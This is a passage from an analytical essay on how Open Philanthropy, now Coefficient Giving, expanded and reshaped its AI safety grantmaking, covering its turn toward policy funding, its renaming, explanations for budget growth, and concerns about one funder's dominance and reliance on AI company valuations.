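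Berger's account suggests that disbelief played a part. For several years he had expected, on some level, that AI progress would probably slow down. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had, citing METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. He changed his mind when he saw the predicted systems arrive. The 10% forecast was enough to justify entering the field, but not to persuade a sceptical manager to rearrange the whole budget.

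The funder gave a different reason for tripling its technical grants. Better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so staff thought progress now depended more on money and talent than on finding a useful way to do the research. This reasoning would hold even if transformative AI were 30 years away.

### What the funder dropped or reversed

The clearest reversal was on policy. In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation would probably be unhelpful or harmful, and he wanted institutions that could judge when it was needed. The 2019 Georgetown centre fitted that aim, but later work went further. By October 2025 governance and policy was one of the AI programme's three areas, alongside technical safety research and training more people. Muehlhauser's team built up the American policy grants, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving put Caleb Watney, from the think tank Institute for Progress,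 in charge of a new team to run them. Forbes India reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's grants also support policy advocacy and lobbying.

Tuna explained the change by comparing AI to nuclear energy. She said early accidents caused nuclear power to be "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States, and that thoughtful rules before the accidents would have left more room for innovation. Fear of bad regulation had led Karnofsky to conclude that governments should wait, but Tuna thinks waiting makes a bad law more likely. Her view is more persuasive now because AI systems are powerful enough to cause accidents. It might have been wrong in 2016, when nobody knew what a useful rule would require.

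The funder has also mostly stopped publishing long write-ups of its grants. The public note on the RAND gift names the recipient, the staff member who recommended it, the focus area and an earlier grant, but includes no reservations or account of the alternatives. The gift was twelve times the size of the first MIRI grant, which Open Philanthropy had explained at great length. Staff could hardly have written that much about each of the 226 AI grants for 2025 counted in the funder bulletin, but they could do so for the ten largest. Donors who now copy the funder's choices need the reasoning more than the few who did so in 2016.

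Berger saw the loss of the in-house researchers as partly good news, since the research organisations METR and Forethought could now do that work. But he also felt a growing need for people who could turn strategy papers into grant plans, and called rebuilding such a team a possible priority for 2026. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had come from this kind of internal research.

In October 2025 the programme on "potential risks from advanced AI" was renamed Navigating Transformative AI, adopting the term Karnofsky defined in 2016. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), staff explained that people had mistaken them for opponents of technology. They added that the vast majority of the work they funded still aimed to prevent catastrophes, that they were not leaving any area of grantmaking, and that they might also fund ways to secure unusually good outcomes from AI.

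A month later Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the organisation's role as an adviser to many donors as the main reason. Staff had also met journalists who thought Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, on whose board it once had a seat.

AI has also spread into the funder's other programmes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10 million to $30 million on global health in an era of transformative AI, especially in poorer countries. Karnofsky had ranked the economic effects of AI below catastrophic risks, partly because he expected others to pay attention to them. This call covers research and policy on who gains and loses from AI, and excludes proposals to build new AI tools for specific health outcomes.

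### Other explanations for the growth

The strongest alternative to the early commitments as an explanation for today's budget is fast progress in AI. It fits the timing and seems to have influenced other donors too. According to estimates in the funder bulletin, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, will go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic will go from $30 million to $100 million. Neither made the decisions that Open Philanthropy made in 2016, so the growth must have a cause common to all of them.

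But the bulletin also contains evidence that the early commitments mattered. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new ones. The timing of the money seems to have depended on progress in AI, and its sources on who was already interested. If Open Philanthropy had ignored AI in 2016, a foundation of its size might have entered in 2023 or 2024, when the subject became respectable. That foundation would have found fewer organisations to fund, because the Berkeley centre and MATS might not have existed without Open Philanthropy's early grants.

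The donors' own views are harder to separate from the funder's. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and gave $10 million to MIRI in his own name, and he is among the initial donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund for AI safety work. He and Tuna want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, and it keeps growing. Their wealth explains why the total budget rose, but not why AI's share did. Global health has received the largest part of their giving. They formed their views while Karnofsky and his colleagues were advising them, so their enthusiasm for AI safety may have come from the early work.

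Effective altruism grew a lot after 2016, and many grantees and staff came from it, but its growth doesn't match the timing of the AI spending. According to the 2025 update of historical funding data, grantmaking associated with the movement appeared to fall after 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, lost his fortune. The update's compiler later added data that changed some of its conclusions. AI grants rose fastest when the effective altruism label was least popular, and Berger told Smith that the label now carried "a lot of baggage". The movement still supplied people and arguments, but it was not an independent cause, because Open Philanthropy was paying for much of its infrastructure. Berger said in the same interview that his organisation still does.

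In its report on 2023, Open Philanthropy said its early commitment had contributed to awareness of AI risks and to first steps to reduce them. As an example, it cited the headlines won by the Center for AI Safety, a grantee. This modest claim is fair, because although the centre drew attention mainly because ChatGPT had made people curious about AI, Open Philanthropy can take credit for funding a group that was ready to answer their questions.

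### One funder's weight

Outside estimates for 2025 attribute to Coefficient Giving nearly three-quarters of the money from the eleven funders in the bulletin. Its share would fall to a little over half in 2026 because the others are growing faster. These percentages are rough, since some money passes through more than one of the funders. Even so, the share is large enough that one organisation's opinion of a research group can decide whether the group survives. This was already a danger when the field was small enough for a $500,000 grant to send a signal.

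When EA Funds launched its own fund for transformative AI, it argued that funders often start from a view of what should exist and look for someone to build it. This works for ideas that somebody has already thought of, but open applications also find projects that nobody knew to ask for. Coefficient Giving takes some applications but usually finds grants through its own research, according to the bulletin. Independence from funders is also a concern for the press. Transformer, which covers AI policy, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors that Coefficient Giving was its primary funder.

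Berger accepts that the funder's choices often lack majority support. He told Smith that philanthropy was well placed to back causes with a strong ethical argument but too few votes or customers, such as global health and farm animals. This argument justifies the choice of causes better than it justifies concentrating the money in one funder, since ten funders could each support unpopular causes without any one dominating the field.

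A newer criticism concerns the source of future funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend nearly $40 billion, or by Berger's comparison four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that outside scrutiny of the most advanced AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that people who examine AI companies would have the most money when investors were most enthusiastic about those companies.

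Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how the field would cope if AI companies' value fell by 80% within two years. By the time he published in November, Anthropic had gone public. He suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the other early donor to the field, were also heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted put the chance of such a crash above 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not matter, because safety funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled. That is partly right, but a fall in share prices would cut grants within a year or two, while models already released would stay in use.
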